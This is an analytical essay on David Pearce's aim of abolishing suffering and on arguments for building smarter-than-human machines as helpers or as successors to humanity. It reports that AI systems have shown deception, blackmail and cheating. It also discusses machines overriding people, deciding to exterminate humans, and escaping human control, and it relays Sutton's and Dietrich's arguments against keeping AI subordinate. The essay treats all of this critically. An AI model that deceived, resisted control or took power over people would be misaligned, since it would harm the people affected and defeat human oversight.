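# Human limits, the goal of ending suffering, and whether to build smarter machines

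## A future without suffering and the argument that humans will fail to reach it

Abolitionism, in the ethics of technology, is the view that technology can and should end involuntary suffering in all sentient life. Suffering here means conscious experience that is bad for the one who has it, such as pain, dread or despair. The British philosopher David Pearce gave the best-known statement of the view in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), and he expects people to end suffering by altering their own biology and that of other animals. Other writers doubt that humans are clever enough, or good enough, to finish this task. Some of them conclude that humanity should build machines that are smarter and morally better than humans, and that it should not let fear of those machines hold it back.

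### Pearce's goal

Pearce begins with natural selection. An animal that hurts when it is injured and grows anxious near predators tends to leave more offspring than one that feels neither, so the capacity for pain and anxiety spreads whether or not it improves the animal's life. On this account, sadness and discontent often help our genes spread even though they are bad for us. Pearce also attributes the scarcity of lasting contentment to natural selection. He describes a "hedonic treadmill", feedback mechanisms in the brain that pull mood back toward a personal baseline after good or bad events, so that most people would sometimes be bored or miserable even in a recreated Garden of Eden.

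Pearce (2017) expects little from social reform. In *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, he cites twin studies suggesting that a person's baseline happiness is partly heritable. He then goes much further, claiming that wealth, political reform and even eternal youth would leave people, on average, not significantly happier than their hunter-gatherer ancestors unless someone also changed the brain's reward pathways. He concedes that this is difficult to prove and cites suicide rates as support. Suicide rates are a poor measure of happiness, since Pearce himself notes that they typically fall in wartime, when conditions are worse. A baseline that is only partly heritable also leaves a good deal of room for circumstances to affect happiness. The evolutionary account of why suffering exists is better supported than the claim that only biological change can do much about it.

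Pearce argues that technology can undo what evolution produced. He predicts that the last unpleasant experience on Earth will be an event with an exact date, well before the end of the fourth millennium, and that it may be some minor pain in an obscure marine invertebrate. He includes nonhuman animals because he holds that they undergo most of the world's suffering, on farms and in the wild, so ending only human misery would leave most suffering in place.

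Ending suffering differs from reducing it, and both differ from making the world as happy as possible. A drug that cured half of all severe depression would reduce suffering without ending it, while one that made cheerful people ecstatic would add happiness but help nobody in distress. Pearce wants a world in which nobody has to fall below what he calls "hedonic zero", the point at which experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Life above that point could still have ups and downs, because a lesser pleasure is not a pain. He would like the ups to be very high, but he considers maximising happiness far less morally urgent than abolishing suffering.

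### Whether all suffering is bad

The usual first objection is that people need some of their pain. *The End of Suffering* (Power, 2006) recounts that Zurich outlawed surgical anaesthesia in the nineteenth century because the city fathers considered pain a natural and intended curse. It also reports Pearce's guess that the belief in indispensable emotional pain will one day sound just as quaint. The comparison makes his case look a little stronger than it is, because an anaesthetist suspends pain for only a few hours while other people watch over the patient. Someone who could never feel pain would need a substitute for it.

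The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this point to Power with the example of a hand on a hot stove. He thought all suffering was bad in some way, but that a substantial amount of it currently serves a purpose, so anyone who removes the pain must supply another mechanism to pull the hand away. Psychological pain is harder to replace, because jealousy, sadness and even hatred have functions too, and removing them carelessly might leave people flat and unproductive. Bostrom advised waiting until people have the wisdom to do it properly, warning that "fools will build fool's paradises." He still endorsed the aim because, even if not all suffering is bad overall, a huge amount is unnecessary and undeserved. Eliminating that much would already be an immense undertaking. He added that sentient species may exist too far away for anything done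 on Earth to ever reach them.

Bruce Charlton, an evolutionary psychiatrist, raised a different problem in the same article. A society that made its citizens perfectly happy might lose to a competing society that kept them driven and somewhat dissatisfied. Pearce answered that happy creatures are harder to dominate, and cited rats on Prozac that stop deferring to higher-ranking rats. Charlton granted that happy people are often energetic, but Pearce's reply does not address his worry that a state might sacrifice some of its citizens' happiness to get more effort from them. If Charlton is right, ending suffering requires societies to cooperate with each other, in addition to goodwill within each society.

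Public reluctance is hard to interpret. Power reports that in polling for a BBC series, 72% of respondents said they would refuse a legal drug that made them happy, even if it had no side effects, while 81% wanted government to aim for the greatest happiness rather than the greatest wealth. The drug question was about becoming happier, so the answers are weak evidence of what a person in agony would accept.

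### Ranking suffering, happiness and future lives

How urgent the goal looks depends on how one weighs suffering against happiness. Negative utilitarianism is a family of views that give reducing suffering priority over adding happiness. Pearce holds a strict form, in which only acts that tend to reduce suffering have moral value. He accepts the alarming consequence that one would be obliged to end the world if that were the only way to end the suffering in it. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) describes this consequence as the traditional rebuttal of the doctrine and tries to avoid it by basing the theory on needs instead of pleasure and pain.

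Another objection is that, on the strict form, a universe full of joy would be worse than no universe at all if it contained a single pinprick. The ethics website Socrethics describes a milder version that avoids this, in which suffering beyond some threshold of severity takes absolute priority, but happiness can make up for pain below it.

Abolitionists need not be negative utilitarians. Pearce argues that classical utilitarians, who give pleasure and pain equal weight, should also want to end suffering, and that Buddhists have every reason to. The one practical difference is that a painless extinction would completely satisfy strict negative utilitarianism. Its supporters therefore cannot object to a dangerous machine merely because it might kill everyone, but they can object that it might create more suffering.

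A separate question is whose interests count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) distinguishes a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people who exist now count, from an impersonal view, on which the interests of everyone who might come to exist also count. Philosophers often use "person-affecting" more broadly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, for example, the person-affecting intuition is that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. Bostrom's narrower sense is the relevant one in disputes about delaying superintelligence.

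If caution postponed the end of suffering by a century, nearly everyone now alive would die without benefiting. On the person-affecting view, that is close to a total loss. On the impersonal view, a century is a small part of the future that may lie ahead, and a mistake that ruined all of that future would be far worse than the delay. Neither view, as worded here, includes animals, so an abolitionist has to add them.

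### The argument

The argument that humans will fail to end suffering, and should therefore be less wary of smarter machines, is reconstructed from claims by several authors who disagree with one another. None of them makes the whole argument.

1. Suffering comes from evolved design. It persists because the capacities for pain, fear and discontent helped genes to spread.
2. Ending it needs more intelligence than humans have.
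3. Ending it also needs more concern for others, and more cooperation, than humans have.
4. Fear of being replaced will make humans hold back from building minds that have enough of both.

Two conclusions are meant to follow: progress toward a world without suffering will stall, and caution about smarter machines is unjustified.

The evolutionary premise is Pearce's. The claim about intelligence rests on cognitive limits, which are bounds on what human brains can learn, hold in mind, discover or understand. *Stupid Humans*, in Scientific American, suggests that human brilliance may lie at the "remedial end" of what is possible, and that people may never be able to lift themselves higher. This is speculation, and a low rank on that scale would not show that humans cannot end suffering. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the hopeful counterpart in *The Coming Technological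 Singularity*. He wrote that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much more rapid, and may include the creation of still more intelligent entities at ever shorter intervals.

The claim about concern and cooperation rests on moral limits, which are evolved bounds on human concern for others, such as the tendency to favour kin and one's own group. In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich calls humans "morally bounded" as well as "epistemically bounded". Pearce gives a genetic reason for what he calls our "relative coldness of heart". Sisters in many ant and bee species share about three-quarters of their genes by descent, compared with half for human sisters, and he supposes that people so closely related would have loved one another more readily.

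Yet Pearce does not think this coldness is fatal to the project, and he rejects the claim that people must first become much better. His "Principle of Weak Benevolence" is that slight goodwill is enough when kindness requires almost no sacrifice. He says most shoppers who eat eggs will choose free-range ones if they cost only a penny more than battery-farmed ones, but that free-range sales drop sharply when the difference reaches 20 pence. He gives no sales data, and he admits that it is "a big if" whether technology can bring the price of ending suffering down to the equivalent of a penny.

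The premise about fear is stronger than its nearest source supports. Dietrich worries that humans will lack the courage to replace themselves, but he also expects them to build intelligent machines if they can and have the time, because they are natural tinkerers.

Even if all four premises are true, the prediction that progress will stall needs qualifying. Ordinary humans discovered anaesthesia, and they could go on reducing suffering for centuries without ending it. The premises also describe people as they are now. A population that altered its genes might acquire the missing intelligence and concern without help from machines.

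### Helpers, successors and the missing premise

"Caution is unjustified" can mean two things, depending on what the machines are for. As helpers, they would work on problems that human researchers cannot solve, while people stayed in charge or at least stayed alive. Bostrom suggests that in this role superintelligence, a mind much more capable than the best humans in practically every field, might cure diseases, reverse ageing and help to prevent wars. The plan would fail if such a machine displaced humanity.

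The machines would be built to take humanity's place. Dietrich's *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007) proposes a race of machines that keeps what is good in humanity, after which people would bow out. In The New Atlantis, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* criticized an earlier group of such writers, finding their "wholehearted advocacy" of the end of humanity more remarkable than their prediction of it.

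People who want helpers must therefore show that the fear in premise 4 is mistaken because humans would keep their place. People who want successors can agree that the fear is accurate, but they have to argue that it should not count.

Both versions depend on something the four premises leave out. Let *p* be the probability that the machines bring about a world without suffering, and let *G* be the value of that outcome. Let *L* be the value of what happens if they do not, and *S* the value of carrying on without them. Building the machines is better than never building them only if

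*pG* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *S*.

Caution can be the right policy even if all four premises are true, because they give reasons to think *S* is low but don't raise *p* or limit how bad *L* could be. As an illustration, if *G* is 100, *S* is 0 and *L* is −100, building is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 50%. If *L* is −1,000 instead, *p* must exceed about 91%. *L* could be very low, because the possible failures include s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed on Earth. And even if building is better than never building, waiting for a safer design may be better than building now.

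The argument lacks a premise that the machines would be safe and would care about suffering. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) wrote that a controlled explosion of machine intelligence would benefit humanity enormously, while an uncontrolled one could destroy everything we value. The work of securing the good outcome is called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good. A system that fails to do this is called misaligned.

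A machine could meet one of those aims without meeting the other. If it faithfully served an egg company, it might do no harm to any person and still make battery farming cheaper. Dietrich recognizes this difficulty. He calls sympathy the key ingredient that builders would have to supply, though he thinks supplying it is easier than it sounds. Pearce calls it controversial to claim that a superintelligent mind would automatically have great empathy. Without that assumption, more intelligence could simply give a machine more power to pursue whatever goals it has.

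### Four positions

Those who want smarter machines as helpers argue that human limits are the main obstacle to ending suffering, and that people should build minds that can overcome that obstacle for them. Defenders of the replacement thesis, including Dietrich and the philosopher Derek Shiller, believe humanity should give way to artificial beings whose lives would be better. Advocates of biological change, led by Pearce, answer that genetic engineering can remove the roots of suffering and also expand human minds and sympathies. Advocates of caution reply that people with such serious limits should be the last to build a mind stronger than their own, at least until they know how to make it safe.

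## The case for building smarter machines to do what humans cannot

The best-known argument for machines as helpers comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, interprets this as a Cold War judgement that people faced so many complex problems, from the arms race to pollution, that only better thinking could save them.

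### The last invention

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine would be better at it than any human. It could build a machine better than itself, which could build a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and argued that it would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

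In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies a step that Good left out. If humans built the first machine and it is better at designing machines than they are, it can design one better than the best that humans can design, and therefore better than itself. Chalmers says an opponent could deny that human-level AI will come, that AI smarter than any human will follow, or that far smarter AI will follow that. He adds that a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban could interrupt the sequence at any point.

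How capable the machines become depends on the size of each improvement. If every machine designs a successor that is 10% more capable, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as capable as the first machine. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, no machine ever gets more than about 21% ahead of the first. The first machine is by Good's definition a better designer than we are, but each successor may be harder to design than the last.

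Three years earlier, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had described how such machines might be built and what he wanted them for. He thought the main difficulty was building one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with the potential of the baby Newton would cost only slightly more again. People could then educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. He predicted "giant strides every month" in medicine, and expected machines to take over the hardest scientific problems, perhaps leaving human researchers a lesser role. The machines would also need to give political and economic advice, partly to deal with the overpopulation and unemployment they had caused. Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978. He was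 badly wrong about the date, but that does not refute his reasoning.

His famous sentence about the last invention ends with a condition that Chalmers and many others leave out. The claim holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is awkward because people would have to trust the machine's advice on how to control it before they had any independent way to check that advice.

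Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1962 he considered the objection that a machine without pleasure or pain could have no aims. He answered that a homing missile already behaves as if it had an aim, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. The second answer should worry abolitionists, because machines built to help end suffering might then suffer themselves.

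By 1998 Good had changed his mind. Barrat found a biographical note from that year in which Good, writing in the third person, suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He still expected the explosion, but he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

### Why a machine and not a better human

Eliezer Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, but as a teenager he was impatient to see it built. In a mailing-list notice headed *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay called "Staring Into the Singularity" and gave its "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity, the creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence, "as fast as possible". The essay's central idea was that problems are hard only relative to a level of intelligence. No number of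 chimpanzees, working for any length of time, would develop a vaccine, and on this view cancer or war may look hopeless to us for the same reason. He also thought that daily misery and death made delay intolerable.

The essay contained an argument about speed as well, which Chalmers quotes. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers now work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months. The total is

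2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

with infinitely many doublings packed into it. Physical limits rule out the infinity, as Chalmers says, but ten doublings would already make the machines 1,024 times faster. He is more doubtful about the starting point. In his view the main obstacle to human-level AI was finding the right algorithms, which faster hardware does not provide. Yudkowsky himself later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

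None of this shows that the smarter mind has to be a machine. One correspondent wanted to enhance humans gradually instead, and Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that this was too slow. He argued that each round of neurological enhancement would take at least a decade, because it would have to begin in infancy to have a real effect, and he did not expect the world to last that long. He also argued that the first enhanced humans would build AIs anyway, because "it's easier to design a new mind than untangle an evolved one." He added that he trusted humans even less than he trusted AIs.

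In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that weapons based on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, could wipe out humanity first. In the earlier comparison between building and not building, he was claiming that *S*, the value of carrying on without the machines, was close to the value of extinction, which would make even a risky machine look attractive.

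The plan was less clear about what the machine would do afterwards. The seed AI was to improve itself until it "can decide what to do next", which would give it much more authority than a helper normally has.

### The premise Yudkowsky gave up

Yudkowsky could hand over the decision because he thought the builders' initial choices would hardly matter. In the 1998 exchange he wrote that what happens inside a Singularity depends far more on external factors than on initial conditions, and that builders could make their choices last only through "unstable forms of insanity" that shielded the AI from the truth. He was assuming that a sufficiently smart mind would find out what is right and then do it.

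He later abandoned that assumption. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled realising that he had avoided updating his plans for six years, and that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready." Replying to readers of the post, he wrote that "Do the right thing" is the AI itself, not a module. On this view, a builder could not finish an intelligent machine first and add good aims later.

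The abandoned assumption combined two ideas. A smart machine might be able to discover what is right, if there are moral facts, and it might then be motivated by that discovery. The second does not follow from the first. Good's homing missile could store a complete and correct theory of ethics and still fly to its target, because nothing connects the theory to the steering.

Yudkowsky had assumed that any smart mind would end up good whatever its makers were like, which made his distrust of humans a reason to hurry. Giving up that assumption also weakened this argument, because if the initial design matters, so do the faults of the people who choose it. He did not have to retract what he had said about hard problems or the harm done by delay, but he now argues that nobody should build such a machine.

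### What intelligence can speed up

The most detailed recent case for building smarter machines is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei once worked in biology and neuroscience. His company sells AI, and he acknowledges that firms can come off like propagandists when they dwell on the benefits. He describes "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and runs at 10 to 100 times human speed.

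Amodei does not expect this country to transform the world overnight. He borrows the economists' question of what an extra unit of something adds when other things are scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for mice to age may gain little from another genius. He names five things that limit what more intelligence can do:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow, animals age and patients recover at rates that thinking does not change, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
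- Some questions lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so a huge increase in computing power buys only a slightly longer forecast.
- Humans impose constraints, including laws, clinical trial rules and unwillingness to change habits. Amodei thinks some of these are harmful, but he says an aligned AI would not want to break laws or hurt people to get round them.
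- Physical laws set absolute limits, for instance on the speed of travel and the energy that computation needs.

These limits qualify the claims of both Good and the young Yudkowsky. Amodei agrees that AI will probably build better AI, but he expects this to matter less outside the AI industry than people imagine, because everything else will still move at its own pace. But he thinks intelligence can loosen many of the limits over time. For example, better cell models might replace some slow experiments on live animals.

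Amodei guesses that, even within these limits, a great many more brilliant researchers would make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He estimates that about one such discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or money. Some discoveries also seem to have come late. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

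Waiting time is the obvious difficulty. If a share *w* of a project's duration is waiting that nobody can shorten, even unlimited intelligence can speed the project up by a factor of at most 1/*w*, or fivefold if a fifth of the time is waiting. Amodei answers that many of the discoveries are independent, so AI could pursue them at the same time, even if each still took years. This is plausible for tools like microscopes and gene editors. Working in parallel helps less with treatments for ageing, whose effects appear over decades, unless someone finds an early sign in the body that reliably shows whether a treatment works.

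The historical evidence is too thin to support the forecast. Successful scientists get better laboratories and more funding, so when the same people make several discoveries, it is hard to tell how much is due to talent and how much to resources. The use of CRISPR may look obvious only in hindsight. Amodei rightly presents the tenfold figure as a guess.

### Disease, misery and poverty

Within those 5 to 10 years, Amodei expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a human lifespan of about 150 years, among other advances. He thinks cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more. In support, he notes that death rates have been dropping about 2% a year, which he says puts humans on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At a steady 2% a year, though, the death rate would fall by about 64% in 50 years and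 87% in 100, and would take nearly 150 years to fall by 95%. A 95% drop therefore depends on treatments that do better than the past trend, as well as on speeding that trend up.

Mental illness bears more directly on the goal of ending suffering. Amodei guesses that most of it can be cured, including depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress. He expects progress from new drugs, tools that measure and adjust groups of neurons, the theory of how networks learn, and better behavioural therapy, perhaps with an AI coach. Psychopathy and other conditions that may involve the brain's structure would be harder. He also hopes that ordinary anxiety and irritability will become treatable, and that moments of joy or peace that are now rare could fill more of people's lives. This is close to what Pearce wants, with machines doing much of the research. But Amodei does not promise that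 nobody will suffer, and he brings up farm animals in the essay only because lab-grown meat would reduce carbon emissions from factory farming.

He is less confident about poverty, because economies are complex and involve human institutions and corruption. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" is 20% annual growth in the developing world, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in the same period. At that rate, his starting figure of about $2,000 per person would grow to roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so reaching China's level would take the full decade. No large region has grown that fast for so long, and the East Asian economies he cites as a precedent grew at about 10%.

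Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour peace or democracy the way he thinks it will favour health, because both sides in a conflict can use it and it makes propaganda and surveillance easier. The part of his case that rests on intelligence alone therefore leaves out much of the suffering that people inflict on one another.

### What Amodei kept and what he qualified

In January 2026 Amodei published a companion essay about the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He repeated his definition of powerful AI word for word and still expected a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade. He also said he had previously suggested sustained growth of 10–20% a year. In 2024 he had offered 20% as a dream scenario for developing countries, so the later essay makes the earlier forecast sound broader than it was.

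His tone about work changed more. In 2024 he expected people to remain economically useful for some time by doing whatever AI did relatively badly. He now warned that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If machines are thousands of times more productive than people, he wrote, even tiny transaction costs could make trade with us not worthwhile, and wages could be very low. He still thought a larger economy could pay for everyone, but said this would require government intervention, probably through taxes.

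The most important qualification is that the machines might have the wrong aims. Amodei's 2024 essay described a world in which everything goes right. In 2026 he called misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening" and reported that AI systems had already shown deception, blackmail and cheating. But he rejected the claim that training must produce machines that seek power. He argued that models learn a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from human writing, and do not pursue one narrow goal with perfect consistency.

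The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Dario Amodei of dismissing the power-seeking argument by saying that things are complicated and that people who build AI know better. This is a little unfair, because Amodei's point about humanlike motives is a real reason to doubt the argument, but it is not very reassuring. A machine that learns its motives from human writing may also learn the selfishness and cruelty that people hope it will rise above. Even a machine that took animal suffering seriously could be catastrophic. Amodei himself worries that a model could take moral ideas to extremes and decide, for instance, that exterminating humanity is justified because humans eat animals.

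Haggstrom also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble, an objection that better engineering would not resolve. He fears that a man who sees himself as leading humanity to a glorious future will not ask for that consent. Amodei calls for regulation and close public scrutiny of AI companies, including his own, but he considers it untenable to stop the technology or slow it substantially.

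### What the helpers' case must show

Supporters of building smarter machines must first show that suffering persists because of a lack of intelligence. Their case is good for diseases that nobody understands, such as Alzheimer's, and for depression that no existing treatment relieves. It is weaker where people already know what to do. Many proven health measures have still not reached everyone who needs them, and people could stop keeping hens in battery cages without any scientific discovery. A clever machine could also help in these cases by making the kinder choice cheaper, which is all that Pearce's principle of weak benevolence requires. But if people still refused, the machine could only wait or override them, and if it overrode them it would no longer be the helper its supporters described.

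Supporters also need to show that the machine would use its intelligence on our behalf, and on behalf of animals if the aim is to end all suffering. Good made this a condition, and Yudkowsky once thought that intelligence would ensure it. Amodei hopes to use AI against the dangers of rapid progress, but only AI "that is genuinely working on our behalf", which he says is not guaranteed. The machines will be a disappointment if supporters are wrong about the bottleneck. If they are right about it but wrong about the machines' aims, the machines will use the ability that could have cured depression for something else, and people may not be clever enough to stop them.

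## The case for letting machines replace humanity

People who think machines should replace humanity have to show that the machines would live better lives than ours, or treat others better than we do, and explain why humans should make room for them. Their case doesn't depend on the machines staying obedient. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) gives the fullest argument.

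### Shiller's argument

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness, friendship and the capacity for happiness. He thinks it reasonable to guess that this will happen by the end of the century. He also assumes that builders will find it comparatively easy to leave out human vices. Like Pearce, he blames evolution for the fact that we grow old, want things we cannot have and are often cruel to each other, and an engineer would not need to copy these failings.

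Shiller's moral premise starts from a duty that most people accept. Suppose one generation could enrich itself by warming the climate and leaving later generations far worse off. The decision would also change who is born later, so the people living in the hotter world would not have existed without it. Shiller thinks it would still be wrong. His Future Nonmaleficence Principle forbids us to improve our own well-being when future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice affects who they are. Its positive counterpart, the Future Beneficence Principle, requires us to make later generations much better off whenever the sacrifice would be fairly small, again even if different people will exist as a result.

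Shiller argues that the duty not to harm is hard to separate from the duty to benefit, though many people would accept the first and hesitate over the second. Suppose one policy leads to a population with a well-being of 80, and another leads to a different population with a well-being of 50. Choosing the second policy lowers no individual's well-being, because nobody in the second population would exist under the first policy. One can describe the choice as lowering future well-being by 30 or as failing to raise it by 30, and Shiller sees no good reason to condemn it under one description and excuse it under the other. He adds that anyone who counted only harms to the future would have to reject nearly every large policy, since nearly all do some harm in the distant future.

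This leaves room for a middle position, that we owe later generations lives that are good enough. Someone who held this view could condemn severe climate damage and accept policies with mixed effects, but deny that we have any duty to replace decent human lives with superb artificial ones.

Shiller's Artificial Replacement Thesis is that once people can design creatures that would have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, humanity should engineer its own extinction to make room for them. His argument depends on the beneficence principle. He reasons that human lives are far from the best possible, and that the land, energy and materials that support them could support artificial creatures with much better lives. He compares choosing between humans and these creatures to choosing between possible children. The philosopher Julian Savulescu holds that parents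 should select the child they expect to have the best life, and Shiller thinks it makes no moral difference if that child is made of silicon.

He rules out forcing replacement on people who do not want it, and he asks nobody to commit suicide. Instead, humans would have artificial children rather than natural ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last. He says the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial offspring. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty or merely the "good and decent thing" to do, and accepts that people may have a right to keep having human children.

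The principle also applies only if we would sacrifice little. People who badly want human children and grandchildren might have to sacrifice a great deal. Shiller needs a reason to give that wish less weight, so it matters to him whether attachment to our own species is a bias.

In a footnote, Shiller considers the stronger thesis that people should replace all animal life as well, which would end the immense suffering of animals in the wild. He finds this about as plausible as his main thesis. An abolitionist should find it more interesting, because the main thesis leaves that suffering in place. But a strict negative utilitarian would give no weight to the successors' happiness, so Shiller's case for building them depends on the value of adding good lives to the world.

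### Whether imperfection makes life better

One objection is that human flaws give our lives depth. An achievement may be worth more because it was difficult and we might have failed, and people who got everything they wanted might be happy but have meaningless lives. Shiller grants much of this, but answers that builders could give artificial creatures flaws too, such as mortality, gambling problems, or insecurities that usually make their search for love fail. He also thinks it extremely unlikely that humans happen to have just the right amount of misery. We do not consider ourselves fortunate to be susceptible to cancer, and parents do not teach their children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later.

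This is a good answer to anyone who thinks our present share of hardship is ideal, but it makes replacement a less certain way of ending suffering. If the best life contains some pain, the successors will suffer by design. Shiller suggests reducing the kinds of suffering or spreading it more evenly, which falls well short of ending it. The designers would also be to blame if a machine had a weakness such as a gambling problem, whereas nobody is to blame for the weaknesses humans get from natural selection.

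Charles Rubin defends imperfection differently in an essay in The New Atlantis, arguing that love, courage and charity are inseparable from human finitude. He retells a Jewish story about a pious carter who dies and asks God to let him go on being a carter in the World to Come. Shiller could reply that artificial creatures might be finite too, but that would not answer the carter, who was attached to the life he had and never claimed it was the best possible one.

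Critics also ask why we should not improve humans instead. Shiller replies that nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair, and that our traits depend on very complex interactions between genes and environment, so building new creatures from scratch will probably be easier. He applies a double standard here, because he assumes that the builders of artificial minds will get whatever traits they want but expects those who would alter humans to struggle with every constraint. His better argument is that even perfected humans would need food and space, and artificial creatures might need much less of both.

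A third objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could vary far more than humans do, and that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety. He would also accept a token number of humans in small communities, so his proposal need not end in extinction. If natural diversity matters, he suggests, we could return the land that machines do not need to its natural state, but this would bring back the suffering in the wild that he proposes in a footnote to remove.

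Shiller acknowledges that readers may find the paper's conclusion absurd and infer that at least one of its assumptions is false. They could deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had created one. They could also argue that humans have irreplaceable value, or that we owe little to future generations. Shiller calls doubt about whether we could know we had created an artificial mind "very reasonable", but warns that it does not answer the moral question. Anyone who relies on this doubt would have to reconsider if science removed it.

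### Dietrich's case for morally better beings

Shiller wants successors that live better lives, while Dietrich is more concerned with how they would treat others. In his account, children first learn that other people have fears, hopes and pains like their own. They then make what he calls the "Copernican turn", realising that since they matter and others are like them, others matter too. The turn requires sympathy as well as reason, and the more completely people make it, the more moral they are.

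Dietrich thinks we must keep improving morally. Nobody has to get better at mathematics, but people who fall short morally do horrible things to other people and to animals. He believes our evolved moral limits prevent us from improving much further. He traces abuse by stepfathers to a preference for kin, racism to a preference for one's own group and rape to a preference for mating, though researchers dispute some of these explanations. He concludes that if humans cannot complete the Copernican turn, they have a duty to build machines that can, and then to let those machines replace them.

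Dietrich moves too quickly from improving ourselves to building something better. A habitual liar does not fulfil his duty to be honest by raising an honest child. Dietrich could reply that the aim is to reduce harm, no matter who reduces it. But then kind machines could help by restraining or teaching humans, and humans would have to disappear only if neither worked. Dietrich also acknowledges that every nation has now outlawed slavery, although many people still practise it. That fits his claim that moral progress is slow better than his claim that it is nearly over.

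Dietrich expects the machines to recognise wrongs such as slavery as soon as they consider them, and he concludes that they would not kill us. This doesn't follow, because Dietrich himself cares about others and has concluded that the Earth would be better off without humans. A machine with even greater sympathy might agree with him and see no reason to wait for humans to choose extinction.

### Moravec, Sutton and Faggella on successors

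In *Mind Children* (1988), which The New Atlantis quotes at length, the roboticist Hans Moravec described our machine successors as heirs. He held that a person is a pattern and a process, that the body is merely the machinery supporting them, and that "the rest is jelly". A machine that preserved the pattern would therefore preserve the person, which makes replacement sound like survival. But Moravec also expected competition to force these immortals to discard parts of themselves until each had become a completely different being, with its old memories archived at best. Rubin asks who "we" are supposed to be by then. Since Moravec cannot promise that our own minds will last, he must value the spread of mind for its own sake.

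Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to develop reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, thinks that either AI or humans augmented by AI will inevitably succeed us. He gave Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument in an interview:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
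3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The first step describes current politics, which could change, and the last is doubtful, since the most powerful humans are seldom the most intelligent. More importantly, proving that succession will happen would not prove that it will be good. Sutton agrees that it could go well or badly, but encourages people to be positive about it. He says we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, and he warns against feeling entitled to control the future because we were here first. Patel objected that the Nazis were human too, so accepting AIs as part of humanity would not be enough to make us comfortable giving them power.

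Sutton also opposes keeping AIs subordinate. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. In his abstract for a talk called *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) rejected centralised control based on fear and urged people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that change should be voluntary, but he also calls it inevitable, and it could not be both if most people refused to be succeeded.

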